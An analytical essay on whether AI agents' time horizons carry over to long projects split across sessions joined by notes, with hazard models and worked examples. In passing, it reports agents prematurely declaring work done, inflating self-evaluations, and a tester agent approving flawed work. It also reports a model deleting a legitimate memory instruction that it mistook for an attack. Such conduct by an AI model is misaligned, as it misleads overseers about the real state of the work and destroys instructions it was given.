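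Without the prefix assumption, a *k* above 1 could arise because some tasks are beyond the agent at any length. Repeated runs of a task tend to end the same way, as most of GPT-5's did near its horizon. Zhao cites a calculation by Nguyen and Fithian that 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs are unanimous, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. Under the prefix assumption, this pattern means that an agent works reliably up to some hour of a task and then fails. But the agent might just as well fail because the task contains something it could never do, such as breaking an unfamiliar cipher. Human time would then be a loose measure of difficulty, and we couldn't use *k* to tell whether an agent gets tired, lost or confused in hour 30.

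The company would face the same problem with a pilot project. Suppose it runs the first 40 hours of the migration ten times and the agent completes them in five of the runs. If the hazard within the migration falls with *k* = 0.8, the chance of completing all 160 hours is 12%. With a constant hazard it is 6%, and with *k* = 2 it is one in 65,000. These are forecasts for one job, so they differ from the 25% that METR's curve gives for 160-hour tasks in general. They also hold only if the remaining 120 hours are similar to the first 40. If the agent spends the first week converting well-documented tables and the last week switching live invoices to the new database, any value of *k* from the pilot would be of little use.

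Any forecast of success over sixteen sessions based on success in one needs some form of the prefix assumption. That assumption treats the twelfth session as a continuation of the first, but the twelfth starts with whatever the previous eleven left behind, and a handover may add its own chance of failure. It also treats the first session as a complete short task. Each of METR's 40-hour tasks has its own instructions and finished result, but the first quarter of the migration ends with half the tables converted, and a wrong decision about them may do no damage until the yearly reports. Zhao concludes that only experiments on the same task at several lengths could distinguish a rising hazard from task difficulty.

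### Do errors lead to more errors?

Researchers can count errors directly if they use artificial tasks made of many trivial steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary of five-letter words, each assigned a number. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning and no knowledge beyond the dictionary, and all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step. But within 15 turns, even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

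If the accuracy *p* of each step were constant, the 50% horizon would be ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 138 at 99.5%, so a gain that looks tiny on a short test can double the horizon. Accuracy per turn fell as the runs went on, however, which means the hazard rose within a single task.

Models might do worse as a task runs longer because the context grows, or because seeing their own earlier mistakes leads them to make more. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' past answers to include a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, accuracy was still somewhat lower than at the start, but the largest models were almost perfect. With more errors in the history, accuracy fell further at every model size. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning and suggest that a model trained to predict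 the most likely continuation of a text will continue an error-filled text with more errors.

Self-conditioning disappeared in the Qwen3 thinking models, which reason at length before they answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons: reinforcement learning rewards success instead of likely text, and these models don't see their reasoning from earlier turns. Removing old turns from the context also helped ordinary models, but only because each step of this task needs just the latest total. An agent in the middle of a migration usually needs more information from its earlier steps.

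A later experiment suggests that the hazard can rise for one part of a task and not for another. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had the non-thinking version of Qwen3-8B process 400 records one at a time. The model had to number each record, add two figures and flag any record it had seen before. It made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps, and addition errors rose little if at all. The hazard of getting a duplicate wrong rose from 0.2% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. A repeat on another machine gave almost the same result.

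Much of that rise came from the task itself. A record can repeat one from 300 steps earlier only after step 300, and such distant repeats were harder to spot. The model also raised more false alarms as the list of old records grew. It missed close repeats no more often in the second half than in the first. Because the later steps were harder, the prefix assumption failed even in a test with 400 near-identical steps.

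Serval also planted a single error, making the record number in the model's history ten too high. The model carried on from the wrong number in all 20 runs and never corrected it. In another 20 runs, he put a reminder of the true number before every later message, and the model returned to the correct count within two steps.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) likewise reports that an error at one step makes an error at the next more likely, and models the risk per step as growing steadily with the number of steps so far. If that risk starts near zero, the total hazard grows with the square of the task's length. Doubling the length then raises the success rate to the fourth power, which is the k = 2 case. Zhao's estimates of k for frontier models are also about 2, but they concern hours of human work on varied software tasks, so the match may well be a coincidence.

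Evidence from more realistic work is harder to interpret. Sinha and colleagues judged that between 20% and 48% of the annotated failures on each of three agent benchmarks resembled self-conditioning. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a finding that GPT-4, in the SWE-agent scaffold, eventually succeeded with 90.5% of its code edits, but with only 57.2% after a failed edit. However, an agent's first edit is more likely to fail when the code is difficult, and its second edit is to the same code. The drop may therefore reflect a mix of easy and hard edits, just as the success curve may reflect a mix of easy and hard tasks.

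Failure can also make a run longer. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that most wrong chains of reasoning went wrong early and then continued for many more steps, each plausible given the first mistake. Wrong answers were therefore longer than right ones, although the length had not caused the error. This would mislead an analyst who measured hazard by the agent's running time. Human task time avoids the problem because it is the same for every run of a task.

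### Recovery, and the comparison with people

Whether errors pile up depends on how often an agent repairs them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* models this with three per-step probabilities: that the agent introduces an error, that it repairs an existing error, and that an unrepaired error ruins the run. If the chance of introducing an error is 3% and the chance that an unrepaired error ruins the run is 5%, about 11% of runs survive 100 steps without repairs. With a 30% chance of repair at each step, about 68% survive. In both cases, the hazard (the chance that a surviving run fails at the next step) rises at first because every run starts without errors, but with repairs it soon levels off at about 0.4% per step.

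Actual agents repair many of their errors. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors made by agents browsing the web or using desktop software. The agents recovered from 725 without help, often within a few steps. Recovering from one error also seemed to help with later errors of the same type, which is the opposite of self-conditioning. But *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) cites work showing that a second attempt fails more often when the failed one is still in the context. Clearing the context removes this influence but also discards whatever the agent had learned about the cause of the failure.

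Sinha and colleagues point out that people usually get better at executing a task with practice, and METR's human results seem to fit. Ord noted that people succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, they would have succeeded on 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. He suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier failures. He also noted that METR's human curve combines people of different ability, so the most able would account for a growing share of the successes as tasks got longer, even if nobody improved along the way. The value of 0.37 for people is therefore no better a measure of learning than 0.6 is for agents.

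## Why might sessions joined by notes follow a different trend?

An agent can fail a multi-session task because it makes a mistake during a session, as on any of METR's tasks, or because something it learned is lost or distorted in the handover to a later session. Newer models may reduce these two risks at different rates. If the handover risk falls more slowly, handovers will eventually cause most failures, and the horizon for multi-session work will then grow more slowly than METR's trend.

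### One handover, step by step

*Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, which Anthropic published in November 2025, describes a scaffold for this kind of work. It compares an agent's sessions to engineers working in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the last one. In its example, Claude Opus 4.5 was given only a short request and automatic compaction, and failed to build a production-quality copy of claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website. The model tended to attempt everything at once and run out of context in the middle of a feature. The next session then found half-written code with no explanation and spent substantial time getting the basic site working again. Later in a project, a new session would often see how much already worked and declare the job done.

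Anthropic's engineers therefore gave the first session the separate job of preparing the project for the others. It writes a script that starts the website, a progress file for logging each session's work, and a list of features. It also sets up Git, a version-control system that saves each state of the code (a "commit") with a message about what changed. The feature list for the claude.ai copy had more than 200 entries. One entry describes how the "new chat" button should create a fresh conversation, lists the steps for checking this, and has a field for whether the feature passes. Every feature is initially marked as failing, so later sessions can see how much work remains.

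In each later session, according to a summary of a talk by Anthropic staff from the conference AI Engineer (2026), the agent first checks which directory it is in and reads the progress file. It then runs the start-up script, works on one feature and tests it in a browser as a user would. Before the session ends, Anthropic has the agent commit the code and update the progress file. The code should by then be orderly enough for another developer to start a new feature without cleaning up first.

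At the end of the third session of the billing migration, the agent has much more in its context than it will pass on. It knows that invoices from before 2015 are in Canadian dollars, which old contract it learned this from, and which two conversion methods it tried and rejected. It writes "old invoices converted, CAD" in the progress file, commits the code, and the scaffold clears the context. In the fourth session, the agent reads that line and the recent commit messages. By the twentieth session, the file also contains entries from the sixteen sessions in between. The agent has to find the line, connect it with the yearly reports and write code that follows it.

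### Where a handover can fail

The agent may never write the rule down, because it has to choose what to keep before it knows what later sessions will need. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, call this the write-before-query barrier. In the third session, the converted tables work, so the agent has no particular reason to record why they work.

Recording everything doesn't solve this. Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026), a Hungarian press account of Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026), describes Claude Sonnet 3.7 playing the video game Pokémon Red with a folder for notes. After about 10,000 steps, it had 413 files in 225 folders and had won one progress badge. The notes soon went out of date because the state of the game kept changing, and the model once spent 17 steps creating and deleting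 files without making a move. Claude Fable 5 wrote less than a twentieth as much and won four badges. Anthropic attributes its advantage to recording only what the game didn't display. The technology writer Thomas, in *Claude tournait en rond dans Pokémon*, points out that the comparison rests on one game per model, as described by Anthropic. Recording only what can't be looked up still makes sense for the migration, because any session can check the database to see which tables have been converted, but not to learn why an earlier session chose Canadian dollars.

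A note can also be false. Later in the game, the player has to cross a cave system from west to east. Claude used a building near the western entrance as a landmark but recorded it as being on the eastern side, so whenever it left the building, it believed it had already crossed. Qubit reports that Claude fell from the same one-way ledge three times, walked back to the previous town and never reached the city beyond the cave. The researchers then had Claude compare the same notes with a verbatim log of the session, a process Anthropic calls dreaming. Claude found and corrected the error, then reached the city in just under 2,000 steps. This is a single case that the developer chose to publish, but Claude started with the same folder of notes both times, so the false entry is the most likely cause of the earlier failure.

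A true note can become false when the project changes. According to lecture slides on project memory from UT Austin, a note kept after its cause is gone misdirects later work. Bronsdon (2026), in *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem*, reports a test in which the facts changed after an agent had recorded them. An agent that only ever added to its memory scored 0.21, while one with no memory scored 0.31, so notes can leave an agent worse off than having none.

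The feature list is vulnerable to false entries too, because the agent that builds a feature also marks it as passing. In later work on scaffolds, published in March 2026, Anthropic found that agents confidently praised their own output even when it was plainly mediocre. It added a second agent to test the running application. Before each piece of work, the two agents agreed in writing on the criteria for finishing it, which numbered 27 in one case. The testing agent needed several rounds of tuning, because at first it would find real problems and then justify approving the work anyway. Storing the feature list as JSON, a structured data format, may help a little. Anthropic's team chose JSON because its models were less likely to overwrite it than a plain text document, but AI Engineer notes that the format can't prevent a destructive edit.

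Even a correct note doesn't help if a later session fails to find it. Zhu and colleagues planted facts in long series of simulated conversations and questioned agents about those facts at intervals. One memory system kept the whole history and retrieved the passages most similar to each question, but its accuracy fell as similar entries accumulated, even for facts that had never changed. The agent rarely declined to answer, and increasingly gave a value that belonged to someone else. An agent on the migration could similarly apply the wrong currency rule if its notes contained separate rules for invoices, refunds and supplier payments.

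Zhu and colleagues found that agents did even worse when they had to use a fact in a task, such as writing an email to the user's gym, than when they were asked for it directly. A direct question tells the agent what to look for. The agent writing the yearly reports has no such prompt to check the currency, because it doesn't know that the currency is in doubt.

The agent may also read a note and not act on it. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Memory Isn't Learning*, describes building software with Claude, which saved a lesson after each failure and reread its lessons at the start of every conversation. One bug still occurred five times. This is one developer's experience, but Zhu and colleagues observed something similar in memory systems that place all the notes in the context. When agents using these systems got a task wrong, the value they needed was often in the context, but they missed it while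 occupied with the task.

Finally, an agent can copy a wrong entry into new notes. Suppose that in its ninth session, an agent shortens the progress file and changes "old invoices converted, CAD" to "invoices are in CAD". In the next sessions, it applies this rule to recent invoices too and repeats it in new entries. By the twentieth session, the rule appears in several files, and each appearance looks like independent confirmation. Serval's planted numbering error persisted in the same way within a single context. Anthropic worried that errors in a project's first document could cascade like this, so it told its planning agent to describe the product and leave detailed technical choices to later steps.

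Any of these failures could put the same wrong total in a yearly report. To tell them apart, Zhu and colleagues ask the same questions under three conditions. In the first, the agent uses its own notes and search. In the second, a perfect search gives it every relevant note it has stored. In the third, it receives the relevant passages of the original history. Suppose its accuracy in the three conditions is 60%, 75% and 95%. The 5% of questions it gets wrong with the original passages are failures to use the evidence. Its accuracy is 20 points lower with perfect search of its notes because of what it wrote or failed to write, and another 15 points lower with its own search because that search missed relevant notes. Zhu and colleagues treat such results as a guide to which stage needs repair rather than an exact division of causes.

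### Do METR's tasks leave this out?

Some readers of METR's original paper objected that its tasks favour agents without long-term memory. A programmer might need an hour to write a decoder for an unfamiliar file format, but an agent can put all the example files in its context. Fixing a bug in a large program she has maintained for years might also take a programmer an hour, but that job depends on knowledge that may not fit in an agent's context or appear in any file. METR chooses tasks that a newcomer can do, so it would rarely include jobs like the second.

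Long tasks vary in how much they depend on memory. Some are chains of steps that an agent can complete by remembering only the latest result, if it rarely makes a mistake. Others require the agent to learn from everything it has tried so far. An agent could get much better at the first kind, and raise its measured horizon, without improving as much at the second.

METR accepts part of this argument. In his notes on the method's limits, Thomas Kwa lists the difference between low-context and high-context work as one way the benchmark differs from the real world. He describes low-context tasks as isolated and requiring no prior knowledge of a code base. He still stands by the long-run growth rate for software and research tasks, but warns against applying the horizon to every kind of task.

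A context window holds far more text word for word than a person can remember, so a project that overwhelms an engineer's memory may fit into one session. Even when a project doesn't fit, the need for notes makes forecasts less reliable only if agents improve more slowly at carrying knowledge across sessions than at working within them.

### A model with two rates

A simple model, unpublished and with invented inputs, illustrates how much that difference could matter. Let *a* be the hazard within sessions, the chance of failure per hour of human task time. Let *C* be the amount of work that fits into one session, also in human hours, and let *e* be the handover loss, the amount each handover adds to the chance of failing the whole task.

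A task of *T* hours has about T/C handovers. If the hazard is constant, the chance of avoiding every failure within sessions is exp(−aT). The chance of surviving one handover is 1 − e, which for a small *e* is close to exp(−e), so the chance of surviving all of them is about exp(−eT/C). Multiplying the two gives the success rate:

S(T) = exp(−(a + e/C)T)

Setting this to one half gives the 50% horizon:

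H = ln 2 / (a + e/C)

Dividing e by C converts the loss per handover into a loss per hour, which can be added to *a*. Assuming a constant hazard keeps the arithmetic simple, but METR's data can't confirm that assumption.

An agent with a 40-hour horizon when it needs no handovers has a hazard *a* of ln 2/40, or 1.73% per hour. If a session covers 8 human hours and each handover has a loss of 5%, handovers add e/C, or 0.63% per hour, and the horizon falls to 29 hours. That reduction would be too small to detect given METR's usual margin of error, about a factor of two in each direction.

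If better models keep halving *a* while *e* and *C* stay the same, the horizon without handovers is 320 hours after three halvings, but the horizon with them is only 82. After six halvings, the figures are 2,560 and 106 hours. Even if *a* fell to zero, the horizon with handovers couldn't exceed ln 2 × 8/0.05, or about 111 hours.

The next table compares this case with two others, in which e/C also falls.

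| Doublings of the horizon without handovers | Horizon without handovers | With handovers, e/C fixed | With handovers, e/C halves half as often as *a* | With handovers, e/C halves as often as *a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 hours | 29 hours | 29 hours | 29 hours |
| 1 | 80 hours | 46 hours | 53 hours | 59 hours |
| 3 | 320 hours | 82 hours | 158 hours | 235 hours |
| 6 | 2,560 hours | 106 hours | 659 hours | 1,881 hours |

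In the last column, the horizon with handovers is always 73% of the horizon without them, so both double at the same pace. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, an agent with handovers would reach any given horizon less than two months later than one without. In the column where e/C halves half as often, the horizon with handovers keeps growing, but its growth slows until the doubling time is twice as long.

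If e/C stayed fixed, the slowdown would begin early. Handovers cause about a quarter of the total hazard at the start, and half of it once the horizon without handovers reaches 111 hours, which takes about five months at the November pace. Once that horizon has doubled three times from its starting value, handovers cause 74% of the hazard, and further progress within sessions helps little.

Under the model, the migration has a 2% chance of success with handovers and 6% without. After six doublings, the agent would complete 96% of 160-hour tasks if no handovers were needed. With handovers, it would complete only 35% of these four-week projects, even though it would be excellent at each day's work.

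In this formula, doubling the session size *C* to 16 hours raises the ceiling to 222 hours, and so does halving the handover risk *e* to 2.5%. The trend would therefore carry over to work joined by notes if longer context windows doubled *C* each time *a* halved, even if the notes never improved.

### Why the handover loss might fall more slowly

The language model performs only some of the steps in a handover. Zhu and colleagues found that a stronger model fixes failures only in the stages it carries out. In the system that only fetched similar passages, crowding by similar entries lowered accuracy by 37 percentage points with both the older GPT-4o mini and GPT-6 Luna. The search method determined which passages reached the model, so the newer model couldn't make use of passages the search had missed. The newer model helped much more when it also wrote the notes.

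Suppose a handover must pass on one essential fact. The agent has to record it correctly, find it later and act on it, and each step has a 95% chance of success. All three then succeed 86% of the time. If later tests or the code itself allow the agent to repair two thirds of the failures, the handover loss is about 5%, as in the example above. Three doublings of the horizon might come with an eightfold reduction in errors in recording the fact and acting on it. But if the agent still fails to find the fact 5% of the time, the handover loss falls only to about 2%. On a logarithmic scale, that is less than half as far as the hazard within sessions would fall.

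The scaffold's developers can also improve the search, so this limit need not last. But they have to do that separately from improving the model, and the model's score on self-contained tasks wouldn't reflect any such improvement.

### What the model leaves out

A handover failure can delay a task without ruining it. In Anthropic's first experiments, an agent that began a session with an undocumented, half-built feature had to guess what had happened before it could repair the site. Anthropic then had agents in later sessions use the commit history alongside the progress file to understand the state of the work quickly. In the migration, an agent can recover the currency rule missing from the notes by reading the code that converts old invoices. The handover loss *e* should therefore count only failures that nobody repairs. It will be small in projects with thorough tests and much larger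 where a wrong result looks normal, as with the yearly totals.

People can also repair failures, but the work this takes may not shrink in proportion as models improve. Kwa suggests in notes for METR that if an agent needs half as many human interventions, its remaining failures will probably be more complex and take people longer to fix. An example would be a rule missing from the agent's notes, where the resulting errors have spread through seventeen sessions of code.

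In the model, every handover is also equally risky, but the risk may grow as notes pile up. If the first handover had a loss of 1%, the second 2%, and so on, about 58% of runs would survive ten handovers, almost the same as the 61% with a constant loss of 5%. The two cases would therefore be hard to tell apart in a trial of ten sessions. After twenty handovers, the figures would be 12% and 37%. The horizon would also grow more slowly as losses fell, since halving all of them would raise its ceiling by a factor of only about 1.4.

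Growing notes can also reduce *C*. According to the UT Austin slides, memory that loads automatically takes up room in the context of every future session, whether or not the session needs it. If reading old notes cut the useful work in a session from 8 hours to 5, the ceiling would drop from 111 to 69 hours, even if the loss per handover stayed the same.

Notes can also make later sessions better. Anthropic published part of a file in which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote down lessons from its failures while playing Pokémon. The file recorded how to beat a particular opponent, that the player can carry at most 20 items, and that a certain wall had no opening. An agent that reads this in a later session doesn't have to test the wall again. An agent on the migration could likewise record which tables are unreliable and make fewer mistakes in its fifteenth session than in its second.

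In the worked example, such lessons would have to reduce the hazard within sessions by 36% to cancel out the handover loss. That seems possible for today's agents. But after three doublings with e/C fixed, the hazard from handovers would be nearly three times the hazard within sessions, so even preventing every mistake within a session wouldn't make up for it. The lessons would have to make handovers safer. A fresh context can also remove bad influences, as it did for Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it was wrapping up its work too early. If this benefit outweighed what the notes lost, *e* would be negative and the ceiling would disappear.

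The ceiling also depends on how the losses are spread across projects. If half the projects had no handover loss and the other half had a 10% loss per handover, the average would still be 5%. As the hazard within sessions approached zero, agents would complete nearly all the projects without handover loss, so their success rate across all projects would stay above 50% at any length. The 50% horizon would have no ceiling, but the 80% horizon could never exceed 41 hours.

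## Why might the trend carry over to such work all the same?

In the two-rate model, multi-session work falls behind METR's trend only if the handover loss per human hour shrinks more slowly than the hazard within sessions. That loss might shrink at least as fast, because agents could divide a long project into short tasks or improve at note-taking as fast as at everything else. Sessions could also grow to hold more work, and the project's own files might contain most of what a later session needs.

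### Long projects as chains of short tasks

People rarely do a four-week project as one continuous piece of thinking. An engineer works on something for an hour or two, decides what to do next, looks up what she needs and starts again. None of these steps takes as long as a day. An agent that could do the steps and choose them well might therefore finish the migration without a 160-hour horizon.

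Some large projects fit this argument. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR employee, points to agents that wrote a web browser or a C compiler, or ported a giant game, work that would take a person many weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than a naive reading of the agents' horizons suggested. Anthropic relays a report from the payments company Stripe that Claude Fable 5 carried out a migration across 50 million lines of code in a day, which would have taken a whole team over two months by hand. But such work is unusually easy to divide, because the METR employee's examples had very precise specifications and a change across a whole code base probably consists of many similar edits.

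Anthropic has also built a research system in which a lead agent divides a question among helpers. According to *Anthropic Context Engineering*, a third-party summary, the system scored 90.2% higher than a single agent on an internal test. The advantage may come mainly from reading more, because the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. Anthropic reports that with the later Claude Opus 4.6, helper agents improved the BrowseComp result by only 2.8% over the best single-agent runs.

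Dividing a project into shorter tasks doesn't by itself make it more likely to succeed. Suppose the company splits the migration into 40 modules of four hours each. For an agent with a 40-hour horizon and b = 0.8, METR's curve predicts 86% success on a four-hour task. If modules fail independently and any failure ruins the project, all 40 succeed only 0.3% of the time. To have an even chance of finishing, the agent must get each module right 98.3% of the time, which means finding and repairing about seven of every eight failures before it moves on. Independence is a pessimistic assumption, since an agent that can convert one module can probably convert the next, but the argument still depends heavily on the agent repairing failures between modules.

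Under the same assumptions, if the agent keeps repairing seven in eight failures, three doublings of its ordinary horizon raise the project length it can complete half the time from 160 to 760 hours. If the ordinary horizon doubles every 3.6 months, that project length doubles every 4.8 months. If the share of failures the agent doesn't repair also halves with each doubling of the ordinary horizon, the project length doubles about every two months, which is faster than METR's trend.

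Splitting a long job into pieces can be difficult because choosing and checking the pieces may require knowledge of the whole. An agent can be capable of doing every part of a job without knowing which parts it needs. In one of Anthropic's experiments, a single agent using Claude Opus 4.5 built a program for making video games. Its screens looked roughly right, but the characters didn't respond to the player because the code that defined them wasn't properly connected to the code that ran the game. Someone who checked only the program's separate editors could have missed this. A scaffold with separate planning, building and testing agents produced a playable game from the same one-sentence request, at more than 20 times the cost.

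The planning agent had turned that sentence into 16 features, spread over ten rounds of work. When Opus 4.6 came out, Anthropic's engineer could drop the rounds, because the model kept a long build coherent without them. He still needed the planner, because without it the building agent started work before specifying what to build and produced an application with fewer features. In this one case, the newer model needed less help carrying out a plan but still needed help making one.

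Checking is also hard when faults are slow to appear. In a note for METR (2026), a researcher reported that Opus 4.6 had built text versions of two card games, which were mostly playable but somewhat broken. Nearly five months later, he examined one of them more closely and found moderate problems he had missed when he first scored it, including some that would take an experienced player to notice. He found that models' work often looks good at first and worse on closer examination, whereas first impressions of human work are more informative. An agent that judges each module by first impressions would repair fewer than seven in eight failures.

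Decomposition can remove the need for a long horizon, but the agent that divides up the project still needs good notes. Defenders of the decomposition argument can answer that managers divide up projects all the time and that doing so is itself a short task, so an agent that can do other tasks of that length should be able to do this one too. But a manager who spends ten minutes choosing next week's work uses what she has learned over several months. METR's tasks are for newcomers, so they would include those ten minutes only if someone had already written that knowledge down.

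### Better notes from better models

Language models take notes themselves, so training can improve how well they do it. In November 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, its first model trained to work across several context windows by compaction. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* (2025) reports that the model worked on some internal tasks for more than 24 hours, but doesn't say how long those tasks would take a person. The model scored 79.9% on the SWE-Lancer benchmark of freelance software jobs, compared with 66.3% for its predecessor. However, OpenAI ran every test of the new model with compaction on and at a higher reasoning setting than the predecessor's, so we can't attribute the gain to compaction.

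Developers can also train models for handovers on short tasks. A developer can give a model a two-hour task with a context window small enough to force several compactions. If the model is rewarded only when the finished task passes, a summary that omits something important makes the reward less likely. This could work well for facts that the model needs again within the hour. It would teach less about retaining a currency rule that matters seventeen sessions later, because each attempt at a training task with that structure might take days to run.

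The clearest published comparison of successive models comes from Anthropic, which tested three of them on BrowseComp in the same setup, with compaction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% regardless of its compaction budget. Opus 4.5 rose to 68% and Opus 4.6 to 84% as their budgets increased. Evidently, only the two Opus models made use of the extra work that compaction allowed.

Sonnet 4.5 failed 57% of the questions, Opus 4.5 failed 32% and Opus 4.6 failed 16%. The failure rate halved from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, while METR's estimated horizon doubled 1.3 times, from 4 hours 49 minutes to 12 hours. Those horizons are uncertain enough that the two rates could be equal. Some of the failures were also unrelated to compaction, and Opus 4.5 is from a larger class of model than Sonnet 4.5 but not a newer generation. Scores also depend on the scaffold. In another setup, Opus 4.6 scored 45.3% on the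 same test, or 61.6% when it could filter the output of its tools before reading it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that several models scored about 90% by September 2026, so BrowseComp has little room left to show further progress.

Developers have also compared agents with and without notes. On BrowseComp-Plus, a related test, a folder for notes raised Sonnet 4.5's score from 60.4% to 67.2%. Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform*, from September 2025, reports that on an internal search test, automatically clearing old tool results improved performance by 29%, and combining this with a memory tool improved it by 39%. The memory tool therefore improved performance by only about 8% over clearing alone.

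Newer models seem to benefit more from notes. Anthropic had two of them play the card game Slay the Spire with and without persistent files. In June 2026, it reported that the files improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as that of Opus 4.8, its next most capable general model. The announcement included no underlying scores, so the absolute gains could be large or small. In Pokémon, with the same kind of memory folder, Sonnet 3.5 had written 31 files after 14,000 steps, including two near-duplicates about caterpillars, and was still in the second town. After the same number of steps, Opus 4.6 had 10 files and three badges, though it may simply have been the better player.

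Other researchers went further and removed the running history. For each decision their agent made in Slay the Spire 2, the scaffold assembled a fresh message from stored memory, so each one came after something like a hard boundary. The Decoder's *AI agents win at Slay the Spire 2* reports that agents which updated their memory between games reached the sixth to eighth difficulty levels, while those that didn't stalled at the second to fourth.

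All these comparisons measure how much notes help compared with having none. For time horizons on work that depends on notes to double as quickly, the gap between working from notes and working in one unbroken context must keep closing. Notes could become three times as useful while each handover still cut the agent's chance of success by 5%. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a test that measures this gap across successive models.

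Some parts of note-taking also seem to improve more easily than others. Letta, which makes software for agents with memory, tests models separately on using existing notes and on writing good new ones. It found that using notes was closely tied to skills that ordinary benchmarks measure, such as following instructions, but that writing them was a fairly different skill. GLM-5.2, which does well on coding benchmarks, was among the weakest models at writing notes. In one task, an agent's memory held three dated corrections about office orders when a fourth complaint arrived. Fable 5 worked out a general rule, while GPT-5.6 Luna added a fourth correction below the others. Letta's test is private and another language model scores the answers, so outsiders can't verify the ranking. If the ranking is right, though, a rising score on self-contained coding tasks is weak evidence of better notes.

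More capable models can also fail in new ways. In Letta's test, Sonnet 5 mistook a legitimate standing instruction in its memory for a planted attack and deleted it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lists a case in which the model risked disrupting a meeting without checking its memory, which contained a solution.

Notes may also suit only the model that wrote them. In the Slay the Spire 2 experiment, the researchers gave memory built by Gemini 3.1 Pro, unchanged, to two other models. Qwen 3.6-27B's average score rose by 84.5%, but DeepSeek V4-Pro's fell by 18.1%. Switching to a better model halfway through a months-long project could therefore make a company's existing notes less useful.

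Developers are now letting models do more of the handover themselves. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced an experimental feature that lets the model keep notes across context windows and search earlier windows for anything the notes omit. OpenAI acknowledges that each ordinary compaction can leave out details such as why a fix failed. The feature addresses the problem Zhu and colleagues found, that a stronger model couldn't make up for a search method it didn't control. If Astra chooses its own searches, better models should search better. But OpenAI hasn't published results with and without the feature.

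### More work in each session

Fewer handovers would mean fewer chances to lose something. If *W* is the size of the context window in tokens and *r* is the number of tokens an agent adds to its context per human hour of work, a session covers

C = W/r

human hours. *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a third-party specification page, gives Astra's window as 1,050,000 tokens. The session of 8 human hours in the two-rate model would then correspond to about 131,000 tokens per hour. At 50,000 tokens per hour, a session would cover 21 hours, and at 300,000 only 3.5. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes token counts together with human times for the same tasks, so the real figure could lie anywhere in this range or outside it.

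Changes in *C* are somewhat easier to estimate. Astra's context window is 5.25 times the 200,000 tokens at which Anthropic's earlier research system cut off its context. The two systems come from different companies, so this ratio isn't a growth rate, but it indicates how much context a scaffold can gain.

Models must also be able to use the longer window. In a test of picking out the right one of eight similar items in a long text, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5% on texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens but only 73.8% on texts up to twice as long. Astra scored 96.3% on the longer texts, according to OpenAI. If usable means scoring at least 90%, the usable window doubled from one model to the next. However, recall is easier than the migration, where the agent must notice that it needs an old fact before it can look for it.

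Efficiency also affects *C*. OpenAI found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max needed 30% fewer thinking tokens than its predecessor on a set of software repairs, at the same reasoning setting and with better results. If thinking tokens took up the whole context, a window would hold about 1.43 times as much work (1/0.7). The real gain is smaller because files and test results take up space too. OpenAI also added a setting for work where quality matters more than speed, which makes the model think for longer and can use up the saving.

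Scaffolds can free space in the context window by clearing old text. Anthropic reports that clearing cut token use by 84% in a 100-turn web search test, which would make a window last up to 6.25 times as long. But each clearing is a small handover, since the agent loses the details of what it read. Clearing is fairly safe if the agent can get those details back. Anthropic's developer guide describes clearing results that the agent can fetch again and keeping a record that it fetched them.

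### What the project's own files remember

An agent starting a new session in a software project can recover a lot without notes by reading the code, running the tests and looking through the version history. These sources have an advantage over a progress file because they are the work itself or a direct record of it. If they hold four fifths of what later sessions would otherwise need from notes, and the agent consults them reliably, a handover loss of 5% falls to 1%.

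The files rarely show what the agent tried and rejected, or what it was unsure about. In the migration, they would contain the conversion method that worked, but not the two that failed unless somebody saved them. In *Claude Plays Slay the Spire 2*, ndwang describes giving Claude Opus a knowledge base to maintain while it played. The model repeatedly misjudged when an effect called doom would kill an enemy and sometimes expressed outright confusion, but it never recorded its doubts or tried an experiment to settle them. This was one person's trial, but an agent could easily do the same in a code base, where a confident guess and a checked fact produce the same code.

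Outside software, a project's files contain even less of what an AI needs to know to continue the work. For example, it can't run a test in a later session to find out what a client wants. Lee notes that at work it is sometimes unclear what task needs doing, and that people may disagree about whether the result is good.

| Kind of work | What a later session can recover | What may survive only in notes |
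|---|---|---|
| Converting software with thorough tests | Current code, its history, which tests pass | Why earlier attempts failed |
| Research | Saved data and finished analyses | Abandoned ideas, doubts about a source |
| Work with clients or colleagues | Emails and signed documents | What people said in calls, which requests they have dropped |
| Running a live service | Its present condition | Earlier readings, if no system logs them |

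The argument is therefore strongest for the kind of work in METR's original trend, software with automatic tests. It gives little reason to expect the trend to carry over to projects in which the agent mostly talks to people or must learn from failed experiments. Even for the billing migration, the argument holds only in part. An agent can recover the state of the tables from the database, but if an accountant mentions in a call that she will correct the duplicate refunds by hand next month, a later session may correct them again unless the agent made a note of the call.

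### Equal growth or a higher level

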